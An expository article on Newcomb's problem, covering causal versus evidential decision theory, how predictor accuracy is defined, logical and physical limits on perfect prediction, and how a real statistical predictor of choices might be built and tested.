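# Predicting an agent and modelling its decisions: whether the predictor of decision theory is a practical device or only a logical one

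## What does it mean to predict what an agent will do?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. An agent is anything that makes choices. In most of the literature it is a person, though a firm or a computer program may qualify. Decision theorists rely largely on thought experiments, and several of the best known include a predictor, which is any person, instrument or procedure that produces a statement of what an agent will choose before the agent chooses. Writers usually give this predictor an excellent record and say little about how it works.

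Newcomb's problem is the most discussed of these cases. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, in the essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*). After fifty-seven years of argument, there is still no consensus (Neal 2026, *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*).

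### Newcomb's problem

A person faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, which she can see. The closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor predicted her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it predicted she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted she would take both. She knows these rules and that the predictor is reliable, but she does not know what it predicted. By the time she chooses, nobody can change what is in the boxes.

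| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This table supports two lines of reasoning. The first is that, within each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing is better whatever the predictor expected. Decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing. The second is that, with a reliable predictor, almost everyone ends up in the top left or bottom right cell, so one-boxers almost always get $1,000,000 and two-boxers almost always get $1,000.

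*Scientific American* presented Newcomb's problem in 1973, and Nozick discussed readers' letters about it in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column the magazine printed the following year. Of the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured taking only the closed box and 37 favoured taking both. Five recommended some form of cheating. The other 17 objected to the set-up, 13 because their writers thought its conditions impossible or inconsistent and four because their writers thought the predictor's existence led to a contradiction. Nozick also corrected many one-boxers' belief that two-boxers are trying to outwit the predictor. A convinced two-boxer fully expects to go home with $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is right.

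### Two theories of the choice

Each line of reasoning has a general theory behind it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it should choose the act whose performance would be evidence for the best outcome. The two theories usually agree. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying is good evidence that she will pass because it helps her to pass, so she should study under either theory.

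In Newcomb's problem, taking only the closed box is evidence that it contains the million but does not cause the million to be there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes one-boxing as auspicious but not efficacious.

The size of the gap depends on how good the predictor is. Let R be its accuracy, the probability that the prediction is right given the act the person actually chooses, and take R to be the same for both acts. The expected payoffs under EDT are then

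one box: R × $1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $900,000. Two-boxing has an expected payoff of $101,000, of which $100,100 comes from the one case in ten where the predictor errs and $900 from the other nine. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box.

The predictor does not need to be anywhere near that good. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever

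R × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, so R > 0.5005. A predictor at this threshold gets 1,001 choices right out of 2,000, where guessing by coin toss would average 1,000. The threshold is so low because the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the open one. If it held only ten times as much, the threshold would rise to 0.55. The calculation also treats each extra dollar as worth the same to the chooser. Nozick pointed out that several of his correspondents had assumed this in arriving at .5005, and that the cutoff would otherwise be different.

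R plays no part in the causal calculation. Let p be the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, that the million is already in the box. Since her act cannot affect what is inside, a causal theorist uses the same p for both options:

one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more for every value of p, so the two theories give opposite advice at any accuracy above 0.5005. People's intuitions may not divide at the same point. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6, and thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal, however, expects that many people would take one box even at 0.6, and notes that philosophers commonly discuss the problem with a predictor that is 90% reliable.

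Causal theorists often defend their answer with cases in which nobody is tempted to choose an act because of what it is evidence for. In Nozick's example, a man does not know which of two men was his father. One of the two died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would slightly prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but choosing baseball would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since no career can change who his father was. But he also argued that a clear case does not settle an unclear one until somebody explains why the unclear one is less clear.

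One-boxers answer that the only aim in the problem is to get as much money as possible, and people who take one box get more. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the two-boxers' reply with air travel. Business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket will not make anyone rich. On this view, the successful one-boxers were lucky in what the predictor had set before them, and each could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

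### What the accuracy of a predictor measures

The evidential case for taking one box depends on R, which is a stricter measure than the share of predictions that turn out right. Suppose that Nadia has dinner at the same restaurant every Friday and orders the fish nine times in ten. A friend who writes "fish" on a slip of paper before every dinner will be right 90% of the time. But he will be right every time she orders the fish and wrong every time she orders something else. Someone who knows what she ordered learns nothing from the slip, because it never varies.

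A predictor of this kind would be useless for Newcomb's problem. If nine people in ten took one box, it could fill the closed box for everybody and still be right 90% of the time, and each two-boxer would receive $1,001,000. The definition of R rules this out by requiring the same accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal defends the definition by arguing that it separates the predictor's skill from the proportion of people who make each choice.

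Neal also requires that nothing the chooser knows about herself should move her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given the act she chooses, away from R. An observer can estimate R from past episodes, but the chooser needs a credence about her own case, and she may have information that the record does not reflect. On a night when Nadia has a bad stomach, for example, she has reason to discount a written prediction based on forty ordinary Fridays. Without Neal's condition, the chooser could not simply put R into the evidential sum.

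### Three distinctions at one dinner table

The friend with the slips of paper is a practical device, meaning a predictor that somebody could build, run on information available before the choice, and test for errors. After a year of Fridays he can count his misses. A puzzle might instead begin, "Suppose that someone always knows in advance what Nadia will order", and ask whether she should then bother to read the menu. That predictor is a logical device. Its accuracy is stipulated for the sake of the argument, so it makes no sense to ask for its record. Nozick's predictor has features of both. He describes a being that has already predicted many choices correctly, but that record is part of the story. Could anyone build a predictor good enough for Newcomb's problem, and is the argument weaker if nobody can?

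A practical predictor also needs a method, and methods differ in whether they represent how the agent decides. The friend may forecast Nadia's order from facts that correlate with it, such as her past orders, the weather or the day of the month. He then needs no opinion about why she orders what she does. Alternatively, he may model her decision, which means deriving or reproducing a choice from the agent's beliefs, aims and way of deciding. If he knows that she dislikes cream, likes anything with lemon and will not spend more than $30, he can read tonight's menu and work out which dish she will pick. On most Fridays the two methods will give the same prediction.

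The most extreme form of modelling is to run a copy of the agent and look at what the copy does. Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a reliable Newcomb predictor would have to work this way. He calls predicting whether a given person will take one box or two "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can do it reliably must have a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of that person.

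Descriptions of Newcomb's problem seldom specify whether the predictor forecasts the choice or models the decision. Nozick suggested that readers picture the predictor as God, or as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states to check a theory of human psychology. Neal allows the predictor to use a person's height, head size, course grades and place of birth. Even a brain scan could be used in either way. A predictor could forecast the choice by matching the scan against those of earlier participants, or model the decision by using the scan to reconstruct the person's reasoning. This raises the question of what a model adds if a forecast can be just as accurate. A model also requires an assumption that a forecast does not. To work out Nadia's order from her tastes, the friend has to assume that she acts on them, so it matters how rational decision theory assumes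 agents are and whether a fully rational agent would be easier to predict.

Now suppose that Nadia cannot decide between the fish and the risotto, so she tells the waiter she will toss a coin and have the fish if it lands heads. The coin lands after her friend has written his slip. She has delegated the choice to a coin toss, but she could also have delegated it to a computer program, a written rule or another person with authority to order for her. Her friend may know her well enough to foresee that she would leave it to a coin, but he cannot tell from her tastes or habits how the coin will land. If he wrote "she will toss for it", he correctly predicted what she decided to do but did not predict which dish she would order.

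Nozick stipulated that if the predictor foresees that someone will base the choice on a random event, it leaves the closed box empty. Neal finds this rule unmotivated, because people commonly randomise in games, and he compares it to penalising anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. Without the rule, it is unclear what would count as a good prediction of a random choice. A forum post, *How to formalize predictors*, lists three things that a predictor might learn about a chooser, Bob, who flips a coin. It might learn only that the odds are even. It might receive a definite answer, drawn at random with the same odds as Bob's coin but independent of how that coin lands. Or it might receive an answer guaranteed to match what Bob does, in which case it has to predict both Bob and the coin. It remains an open question whether predicting the coin takes more of the same skill as predicting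 Bob or a different skill.

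## Could a predictor ever be perfect?

Only a perfect predictor, one whose accuracy R is exactly 1, could guarantee that its prediction matches what an agent does. Some obstacles to such a predictor are logical and would remain no matter how much information it had or how fast it calculated. Others are physical limits on what anyone inside the universe can find out in time. Most of the logical obstacles depend on whether the agent can learn the prediction before acting.

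### An agent that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. When someone feeds it a prediction of which light it will flash, it flashes the other one, so no prediction disclosed to the box can be right, whoever makes it. Ismael calls such a machine a counterpredictive device. Nadia could likewise make her friend's prediction wrong at dinner if he read his slip aloud before she ordered.

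A box that does the opposite of whatever it is told it will do can be fully deterministic. A program that takes in 0 or 1 and outputs the other digit is one example. Determinism is the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every item in nature, and to which the future would be as plain as the past. The puzzle is that in a deterministic universe this intelligence should be able to calculate what the box will do, yet any prediction it tells the box will be false.

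Ismael argues that determinism does not imply that anything inside the universe could know enough to predict perfectly. Only the total state of the universe fixes a future event, and no part of the universe can establish that it knows the total state. In Newtonian physics, any list of past facts is compatible with the existence of an unlisted body whose pull would change the outcome. In special relativity, what happens tomorrow always depends partly on events from which no signal has yet reached the predictor.

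The prediction also affects what the box does. To work out which light will flash, the predictor has to predict its own prediction, because that is what goes into the box. As soon as it reaches an answer, it has reason to change it. But an onlooker who sees "green" go into the box can confidently predict red, as long as she does not tell the box.

The argument by cases therefore does not apply to a hidden prediction. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* adds that a predictor can hide its prediction and still prove afterwards that it knew, either by putting the prediction in a sealed envelope or by publishing it in encrypted form and releasing the key after the event. In the standard Newcomb's problem, the closed box serves as the envelope.

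### Announcing a probability

A friend who cannot truthfully tell Nadia "you will order the fish" might still tell her how likely she is to order it. Let x be the probability he announces, and let f(x) be her actual chance of ordering the fish once she has heard x. The announcement is accurate if f(x) = x, which makes x a fixed point of f. In separate papers in 1954, Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about economic forecasts, showed that an accurate public forecast exists if people's response to it is continuous. In Nadia's case, continuity means that a tiny change in the announcement never makes her chance jump.

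The proof is short for a single probability. Let g(x) = f(x) − x. Then g(0) = f(0), which is at least 0, and g(1) = f(1) − 1, which is at most 0. Since g is continuous, it must equal 0 at some x from 0 to 1, and at that point f(x) = x.

Suppose Nadia is contrary by degrees, so that f(x) = 1 − x. If her friend announces a 90% chance that she will order the fish, her chance of ordering it falls to 10%. Solving x = 1 − x gives x = 0.5, so he can truthfully announce 50%. That probability is correct, but with it he can predict her order no better than by tossing a coin.

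Continuity is also a substantial assumption. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, imagines a rebellious test subject whose name, like that of the coin-flipper, is Bob. If someone predicts that he will do a thing with a probability of 50% or more, he does not do it. If the predicted probability is below 50%, he does it. In symbols:

f(x) = 1 if x < 0.5

f(x) = 0 if x ≥ 0.5

A fixed point below 0.5 would have to equal 1, and a fixed point at or above 0.5 would have to equal 0, so there is none. The most accurate possible announcement is exactly 50%, which differs from the true probability by 50 percentage points. This result depends on Bob's sharp threshold. If he sometimes misread the number by a small random amount, his chance of acting would fall smoothly as x passed 0.5, and there would be a fixed point.

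The 1954 result is therefore little help with a deterministic agent. Given all the facts about such an agent, its chance of acting is always 0 or 1, so f has to jump somewhere unless the agent ignores the announcement. The result is better suited to electorates and markets, where many people respond a little differently and the total shifts gradually.

### When both boxes are transparent

In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The chooser can see whether the million is there, so she knows what was predicted. Her policy is now what matters, meaning what she would do if she saw the million and what she would do if she saw an empty box. She has four possible policies.

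| If she sees the million | If she sees an empty box | Contents that make the prediction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes one box | The million only |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty only |
| Takes one box | Takes both | Either |
| Takes both | Takes one box | Neither |

Someone with the policy in the bottom row behaves like the box with the two lights. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) conclude that nobody can set up the scenario with such a person. Either the predictor is not accurate, or it does not share its prediction.

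A small change to the rules removes the difficulty. The predictor now puts in the million if and only if it predicts that she would take one box on seeing the money. This prediction concerns only one situation, so nothing she does on seeing an empty box can falsify it. The defier in the bottom row then finds the box empty, takes only that box and gets nothing.

The policy in the third row, "one box if I see the million, both if I don't", creates a different problem because either prediction would be correct once disclosed. The predictor can therefore choose whether she gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 and be right either way. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as a way for a predictor to control an agent. In Ismael's simpler example, someone asks an oracle, "What answer are you about to display?" Any answer it displays will be true, so it can choose one for reasons other than accuracy.

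Steering is possible with probabilities too. Suppose that Nadia tends to go along with what people expect of her, and that f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. This continuous function has three fixed points, at 0, 0.5 and 1. If her friend wants her to have the fish, he can announce that she is certain to order it, and she will. His accuracy is then evidence of his influence over her, but it does not show that he could have foreseen her order if he had kept quiet.

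Even so, the agent has some power, because she decides how she will respond to each prediction. If she would take one box whatever she saw, a perfect predictor can be right only by putting in the million. But she must really be willing to take just an empty box and leave $1,000 behind, and with a fallible predictor she would sometimes have to do it.

### An agent that works out the prediction

Closing the box again stops the agent from seeing the prediction, but the agent may still be able to calculate it. Ismael traces the debate about counterpredictive behaviour to a 1965 paper by Michael Scriven, who considered a device that is not told the prediction but has the same information as the predictor. The device simulates the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of the result. To do this, it must be fast enough to finish the simulation before it acts. Speed made no difference to the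 box with the two lights, because the predictor had to hand over its answer.

The predictor can also use the same trick against the agent. In a comment on the forum post *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, Scott Garrabrant imagines that he is a deterministic program. A predictor simulates him and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts he will not pick. He cannot win unless he has an outside source of randomness. In both games, the side that can simulate the other has the advantage. They cannot both run complete simulations, because each simulation would have to contain the other and neither would finish.

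An agent may also calculate the prediction without wanting to defy it. The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* discusses Gary Drescher's "agent simulates predictor" problem. The agent has more computing power than the predictor, so it runs the predictor's calculation and learns what is in the closed box. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can work out, without simulating the agent, that an agent who knows the contents will always take both, so it leaves the closed box empty. The agent's extra computing power seems to have cost it most of a million dollars.

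The post sets out Vladimir Slepnev's formal model of the problem and a companion case that ends better. In both, the agent and the predictor each act on what they can prove. One side reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and has no limit on how long it can search for proofs. The other reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are stronger and can prove that PA is sound (that it proves only truths), but this side can search only proofs up to a certain length. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts will yield $1,001,000, then for a proof of $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and performs the first act for which it finds one. If the predictor finds no proof of what the agent will do, it leaves the closed box empty.

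In the case that ends well, the agent has ZFC and the predictor has PA:

1. The agent can prove that if PA proves it will take one box, then it will take one box, because PA is sound.
2. It can also prove the converse. Its own search is finite, so PA can trace the whole run and prove how it ends.
3. Taking one box therefore goes together with the predictor's having found a proof of it, and so with the million. The agent proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it cannot prove that anything yields more.
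4. It takes one box. The predictor has found the proof and filled the box.

In Slepnev's case they change places, so that the predictor has ZFC and the agent has PA:

1. The predictor's search is now the finite one, so the agent can trace it and prove what is in the closed box.
2. If the million is there, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. If it is not there, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds nothing better and again takes both.
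3. This argument is short enough for the predictor to find. It proves that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty.

The prediction is correct in both cases, so an agent's ability to compute a prediction does not by itself defeat the predictor. It is less clear whether the agent in Slepnev's case reasons badly. One reader of the post pointed out that the agent's axioms do not establish that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and that two-boxing might be right for such an agent.

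Suppose instead that an agent computes the prediction in order to do the opposite. A predictor with sound axioms will never find a proof of what this agent will do, since the agent would make the proof's conclusion false. Under the post's rules, the predictor then leaves the closed box empty. The agent works this out and takes only that box, so it outwits the predictor but wins nothing.

A more powerful predictor could have predicted the defier correctly. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* notes that an outside predictor needs only slightly more computing power than the agent. For example, on inputs of size n, there is a program that takes n^2.0001 steps and can simulate any program that takes n² steps. But somebody could then build a defier with more computing power than the new predictor. So no single predictor with limited computing power can be right about every agent, even though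 for each agent with limited computing power there can be a predictor powerful enough to simulate it.

### Does freedom to choose limit prediction?

Askell draws a broader conclusion, which she calls "deliberation limits prediction", from the story of the rebellious Bob. If an agent is free to choose, it will not always be possible to predict what the agent will do in a given state. This is supposed to hold both for outside predictors and for agents who predict themselves, even if the predictor has full information about the agent and the state, and the agent's way of deciding involves no chance.

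In her story, researchers have a machine that predicts people's behaviour with 99% accuracy. It does equally well with Bob as long as he has not seen its prediction. They then ask it what he will do if they show him the prediction. Either the machine gets him wrong or he fails to rebel. Behind the story are three assumptions that cannot all be true:

- Prediction: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
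- Rebellion: there is a process that, given any prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
- Co-implementation: somebody can successfully run the two together, with the prediction feeding into the rebellious process.

People have given up different assumptions in similar puzzles. Most think that a time traveller could not kill his own grandfather before his father's conception, which amounts to giving up Rebellion. In computer science, the halting problem is to write a program that can tell, for any program and input, whether that program will ever stop. No such program exists, so Prediction fails in this case. Hardly anyone gives up Co-implementation, because nothing seems to prevent the researchers from showing Bob a screen, and it would be odd if the machine broke down every time they tried.

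Askell doesn't think Bob is simply being irrational, because if he enjoys acting against other people's predictions, it makes sense for him to take them into account. She concludes that her claim may well be true but perhaps shouldn't worry us much, since the predictions fail only when they affect the thing they predict.

The argument establishes a limit on prediction, but the limit seems to have very little to do with freedom. Ismael's box defeats disclosed predictions in the same way, and no one thinks a pair of lights is free. "Full information" about the state in which Bob acts would include the number on the screen, and anyone who knew both that number and Bob's rule could predict what he was about to do. The only predictor that must fail is the machine whose output Bob reads. A researcher who wrote a second prediction that Bob never saw could be right every time.

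### What physics allows

Even a hidden prediction requires information, which the predictor has to gather early enough and without disturbing the agent. Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, uses a story to argue that this is possible in a classical, deterministic universe. The predictors are dwarfs many orders of magnitude smaller than the particles that make up human bodies, so they can measure the positions and velocities of those particles very accurately. Their computer can then calculate what a person will do up to 24 hours ahead, much as astronomers calculate the motion of planets.

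The player finds a £1,000 cheque in one of two open boxes. The other box looks empty but holds a cheque too small for any human instrument to detect, made out for either £1,000,000 or nothing. The dwarfs wrote the second cheque almost a day earlier, when they predicted whether the player would take the £1,000.

The dwarfs cannot tell the player what they wrote in time for a defier to falsify it. They can affect large objects only by nudging one particle after another, and the nudges take at least 24 hours and one minute to add up to anything a human could notice. Their predictions reach at most 24 hours ahead, so any message would arrive too late. If the dwarfs could act any faster, they could falsify their own predictions.

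Schmidt also argues that the player influences what the dwarfs wrote, in an everyday sense of "influence", and should leave the £1,000 on the table. The physics of the story does not depend on this argument, but he admits in an appendix that the physics is incomplete. He reports a proof that, under physically reasonable conditions, accurate enough local measurements allow the behaviour of Newtonian point particles to be predicted to any required accuracy. But he had not shown that beings with all the powers in the story could exist.

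Ismael's point about the total state of the universe also applies to the dwarfs. Their computer records the motion of every human-scale particle on Earth, but light that reaches the player at the moment of choice may have set out a day earlier from about 26 billion kilometres away, more than five times as far as Neptune. Nothing on Earth could have detected that light when the dwarfs wrote the cheque. It will hardly ever affect whether someone takes £1,000, but the dwarfs claim to be infallible.

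Quantum mechanics also limits what a predictor can measure. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* finds no known principle in classical physics that would stop a predictor from learning a system's state to any precision without disturbing it. In quantum physics, the no-cloning theorem rules this out. No physical procedure can make an exact copy of an arbitrary, unknown quantum state.

The reason can be seen in a qubit, the simplest quantum system. Its state is a combination of two basic states, α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers. Two copies of it would together have the state

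α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

But quantum processes are linear, which means that what they do to a combination follows from what they do to its parts. A machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly will therefore turn the combination into

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

The two results agree only if α or β is zero, so a machine that copies the basic states cannot copy their combinations. Measuring the qubit instead would not reveal α and β, because measurement gives one of two outcomes and destroys the rest of the information about them. A predictor therefore cannot learn a person's complete quantum state and leave her unchanged.

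Aaronson distinguishes a predictor's inability to learn a system's quantum state from the better-known randomness of quantum measurements. If a predictor knew the state, it could calculate the probability of every measurement result, though not which result would occur. If it cannot learn the state, it may not even have reliable probabilities. Schmidt had hoped to preserve determinism through the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is deterministic. Aaronson replies that this makes no difference to a predictor, since the interpretation gives exactly the same observable predictions as the standard theory.

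Whether any of this protects human choices from prediction is an open empirical question. A single photon might slightly disturb the molecules near one channel in a neuron, and the disturbance might grow until it changed a decision. Or everything that matters to a decision might lie in larger features of the brain, which a scanner could in principle record without harm. Aaronson thinks known physics and biology are compatible with either answer. An ordinary computer program has no such protection, because anyone with access to its code can copy it exactly.

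Logic rules out correctly predicting an agent that is told the prediction and will always defy it. It also rules out a single predictor of limited power that is right about every agent. Physics rules out certainty about any choice that depends on a quantum event or on a signal that has not yet arrived. Neither rules out predicting a person's ordinary choices with an error rate too low for anyone to notice, as long as the prediction is hidden from that person and brains don't turn out to depend on quantum details that no scanner can copy.

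## How accurate are the predictors that can be built?

With the usual sums of money, the two decision theories recommend different choices even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Engineers and psychologists have been building predictors of human choice since the 1950s. Several of the best-known ones score between 50% and 75%, but those scores are hard to interpret without knowing what they measure.

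### Overall accuracy and accuracy given the act

R has to be the same for each act, which rules out predictors like the friend who always writes "fish". But according to Neal, Levi (1975), in *Newcomb's many problems*, counted a predictor as "highly accurate" if it is right about most people. If 99% of people take both boxes, a predictor that predicts "both" for everybody meets that standard. It leaves every closed box empty, so even an evidential decision theorist should take both.

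Let s be the share of people who take one box, R₁ the predictor's accuracy for those people, and R₂ its accuracy for people who take both. Then

overall accuracy = s × R₁ + (1 − s) × R₂

The predictor that always says "both" has R₁ = 0 and R₂ = 1, so its overall accuracy is 0.99 when s = 0.01. A predictor with R₁ = R₂ = 0.99 has the same overall accuracy, but the evidential expected payoffs are then $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Levi concluded that the usual description of the problem leaves its solution open. In *Rational Decision Theory*, for instance, Slezak (1998) describes a predictor that is correct 95 percent of the time, which could mean either its overall accuracy or its accuracy given each act. Schmidtz and Wright avoid the ambiguity by making the accuracy conditional on the act.

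A reported score of 70% or 90% is therefore little evidence of skill without the share of people who made each choice. Ideally, the report should also give separate scores for the two choices.

### Predicting from groups

Neal argues that somebody could build a good enough predictor today, using nothing more exotic than statistics about groups. Groups of people differ, on average, in almost everything. He expects philosophy graduate students to differ from other people in how much they like popcorn and how often they tap their toes to music, and sees no reason why their choice of boxes should be an exception. The title of one forum post, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, names three groups that lean the same way. (Less Wrong is an online forum where people often discuss decision theory.)

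In Neal's worked example the predictor can tell only which of two groups a person belongs to. The larger group makes up 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. The smaller group makes up the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. Out of every 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Take one box | Take both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Smaller group | 110 | 90 | 200 |
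| Everyone | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The obvious method is to predict whatever most members of a person's group do, which is to take both boxes in the larger group and one box in the smaller. This correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73.3%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89.4%). But Newcomb's problem, as Neal defines it, requires equal accuracy for one-boxers and two-boxers, which a fixed rule for two groups will produce only by coincidence.

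The predictor can even things up by randomising. It continues to say "one" about everybody in the smaller group. In the larger group it now says "one" about a randomly chosen fraction a of the members, and "both" about the rest. This makes it right about more one-boxers and fewer two-boxers. The two accuracies are equal when

(110 + 40a) / 150 = 760(1 − a) / 850

Multiplying out gives 148,000a = 20,500, so a is about 0.139. Both sides then equal 0.770.

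No other way of randomising gives a higher accuracy that is equal for one-boxers and two-boxers. When the predictor says "one" more often, it gets more one-boxers right but more two-boxers wrong. For each extra one-boxer it gets right, it gets 90/110, or about 0.8, more two-boxers wrong in the smaller group, and 760/40, or 19, more in the larger group. It should therefore say "one" about everyone in the smaller group before it says "one" about anybody in the larger group. After that, only a can vary, and any change in a raises one accuracy and lowers the other.

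| Method | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "both" about everybody | 0% | 100% | 85% |
| Say what most of the group do | 73.3% | 89.4% | 87% |
| Randomise to equalise | 77.0% | 77.0% | 77.0% |

The method that meets the conditions of Newcomb's problem is therefore wrong more often than the method that ignores the individual. It would also be expensive, because the predictor would put the million in about 311 boxes for every 1,000 participants.

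Another of Neal's examples reaches a much higher accuracy with groups that look no more promising. One person in ten belongs to a group in which 40% take one box, and everybody else takes both. If the predictor predicts one box for a random 94.12% of the small group and both boxes for everyone else, R is 0.9412. Yet out of 1,000 people, it predicts one box for roughly 94, of whom only 38 take one box. The other 56 take both and get $1,001,000, so most of the people who find a million are two-boxers. R can still be high because it measures how often the predictor is right about people who make a given choice. Among the people predicted to take one box, the prediction is right only 40% of the time.

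A real predictor would use more than two groups. Neal suggests combining facts such as whether a person was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts give 16 groups. Twenty facts would give more than a million, and the predictor would have to observe hundreds of millions of people to measure each group separately. A statistical model that allows the facts to interact only in pairs has 231 parameters. Neal would use such a model to sort people into a few bands by their estimated probability of taking one box. The predictor would then measure how many people in each band actually take one box, using a fresh sample, so the final figures would be sound even if the model was badly wrong.

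### How to measure the rates

Neal invented all the rates for illustration, so 0.770 is not a measurement. Running the scheme would require the real rates. The size of each group is easy to find by sampling and counting. The share of each group that would take one box is harder to find, because people often act differently from how they answer a hypothetical question. The hypothetical answers also vary, with some surveys of people with no training in philosophy finding a majority for one box and others a majority for both boxes. One likely reason is that the questions differ in how firmly they rule out an effect of the choice on the past.

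The predictor therefore has to watch people make what they believe is the real choice before it can predict anything. Neal's solution is for the organisers to lie to a large sample of people by telling them that they face a predictor of accuracy R. The organisers might also bribe others to pose as past participants and say that their own choices were predicted correctly. The organisers then record what the people in the sample do.

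This gives the organisers rates for people who believe the accuracy is, say, 0.8. If those rates allow an accuracy of only 0.7, the organisers have to start again with new people and falsely claim a lower accuracy, because people might choose differently when told 0.7. They stop when the resulting choices allow them to achieve the accuracy they claimed. They can then run the problem honestly, though they may need some fake evidence for the first few participants, until there is a true record for later participants to rely on.

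The search might not find a useful level of accuracy. People told that the predictor's accuracy is 0.7 might behave in a way that permits only 0.65, people told 0.65 might behave in a way that permits only 0.6, and so on down to 0.5. Neal thinks this is unlikely because he sees little reason why people should become less predictable when they think the predictor is worse, but he admits that the question is empirical. He says the scheme would take "ample funds and flexible ethical principles", and he does not expect anybody to carry it out.

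### A fictitious program and a rule found afterwards

The psychologists Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, used a milder deception. They mainly studied how uncertainty about another player's choice affects decisions in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. After several dozen questions about such games, they gave their 40 subjects a version of Newcomb's problem in which Box A held 20 points and Box B held 250 points or nothing.

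The subjects read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted this last choice. They were told that, so far, 92% of people who chose only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of people who chose both. The program did not exist. Of the 40 subjects, 65% chose only Box B and 35% chose both.

Shafir and Tversky then found a simple rule, based on participants' earlier answers, that could have replaced the imaginary program. It would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. With prizes of 250 and 20 points, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box when the predictor's accuracy, R, is above 0.54, so a real predictor this accurate would have been enough to create the conflict with causal decision theory.

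But Neal points out that they chose the rule using the same 40 people on whom they scored it, so its accuracy is probably overstated, especially with so few people. The rule was right about 70% of the time, but predicting "one box" for every subject would have been right 65% of the time. A rule that tossed a coin for each subject would match its two scores roughly once in 300 attempts, and there are far more than 300 ways to combine several dozen answers into a rule. A proper test would have applied the rule to new subjects.

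Neal also doubts that the subjects faced Newcomb's problem. The prize was worth about a dollar, which may have been too little to make them think hard or question the program's record. The session, including the earlier questions, took about 40 minutes. The experiment is better evidence that people will take one box because of a claimed record than that anyone can achieve such a record. Still, Neal finds it plausible that repeating the approach until the claimed record matched the program's actual performance would have led to an R well above 0.5.

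### Guessing machines

The oldest measured predictors of individual choices play matching pennies, a children's game. Two players secretly pick heads or tails, and one wins if the picks match, the other if they differ. A player who picks each side with equal odds, independently each round, will win half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does. Chance is therefore 50%, and a machine can do better than that on average only if the person's choices follow a pattern.

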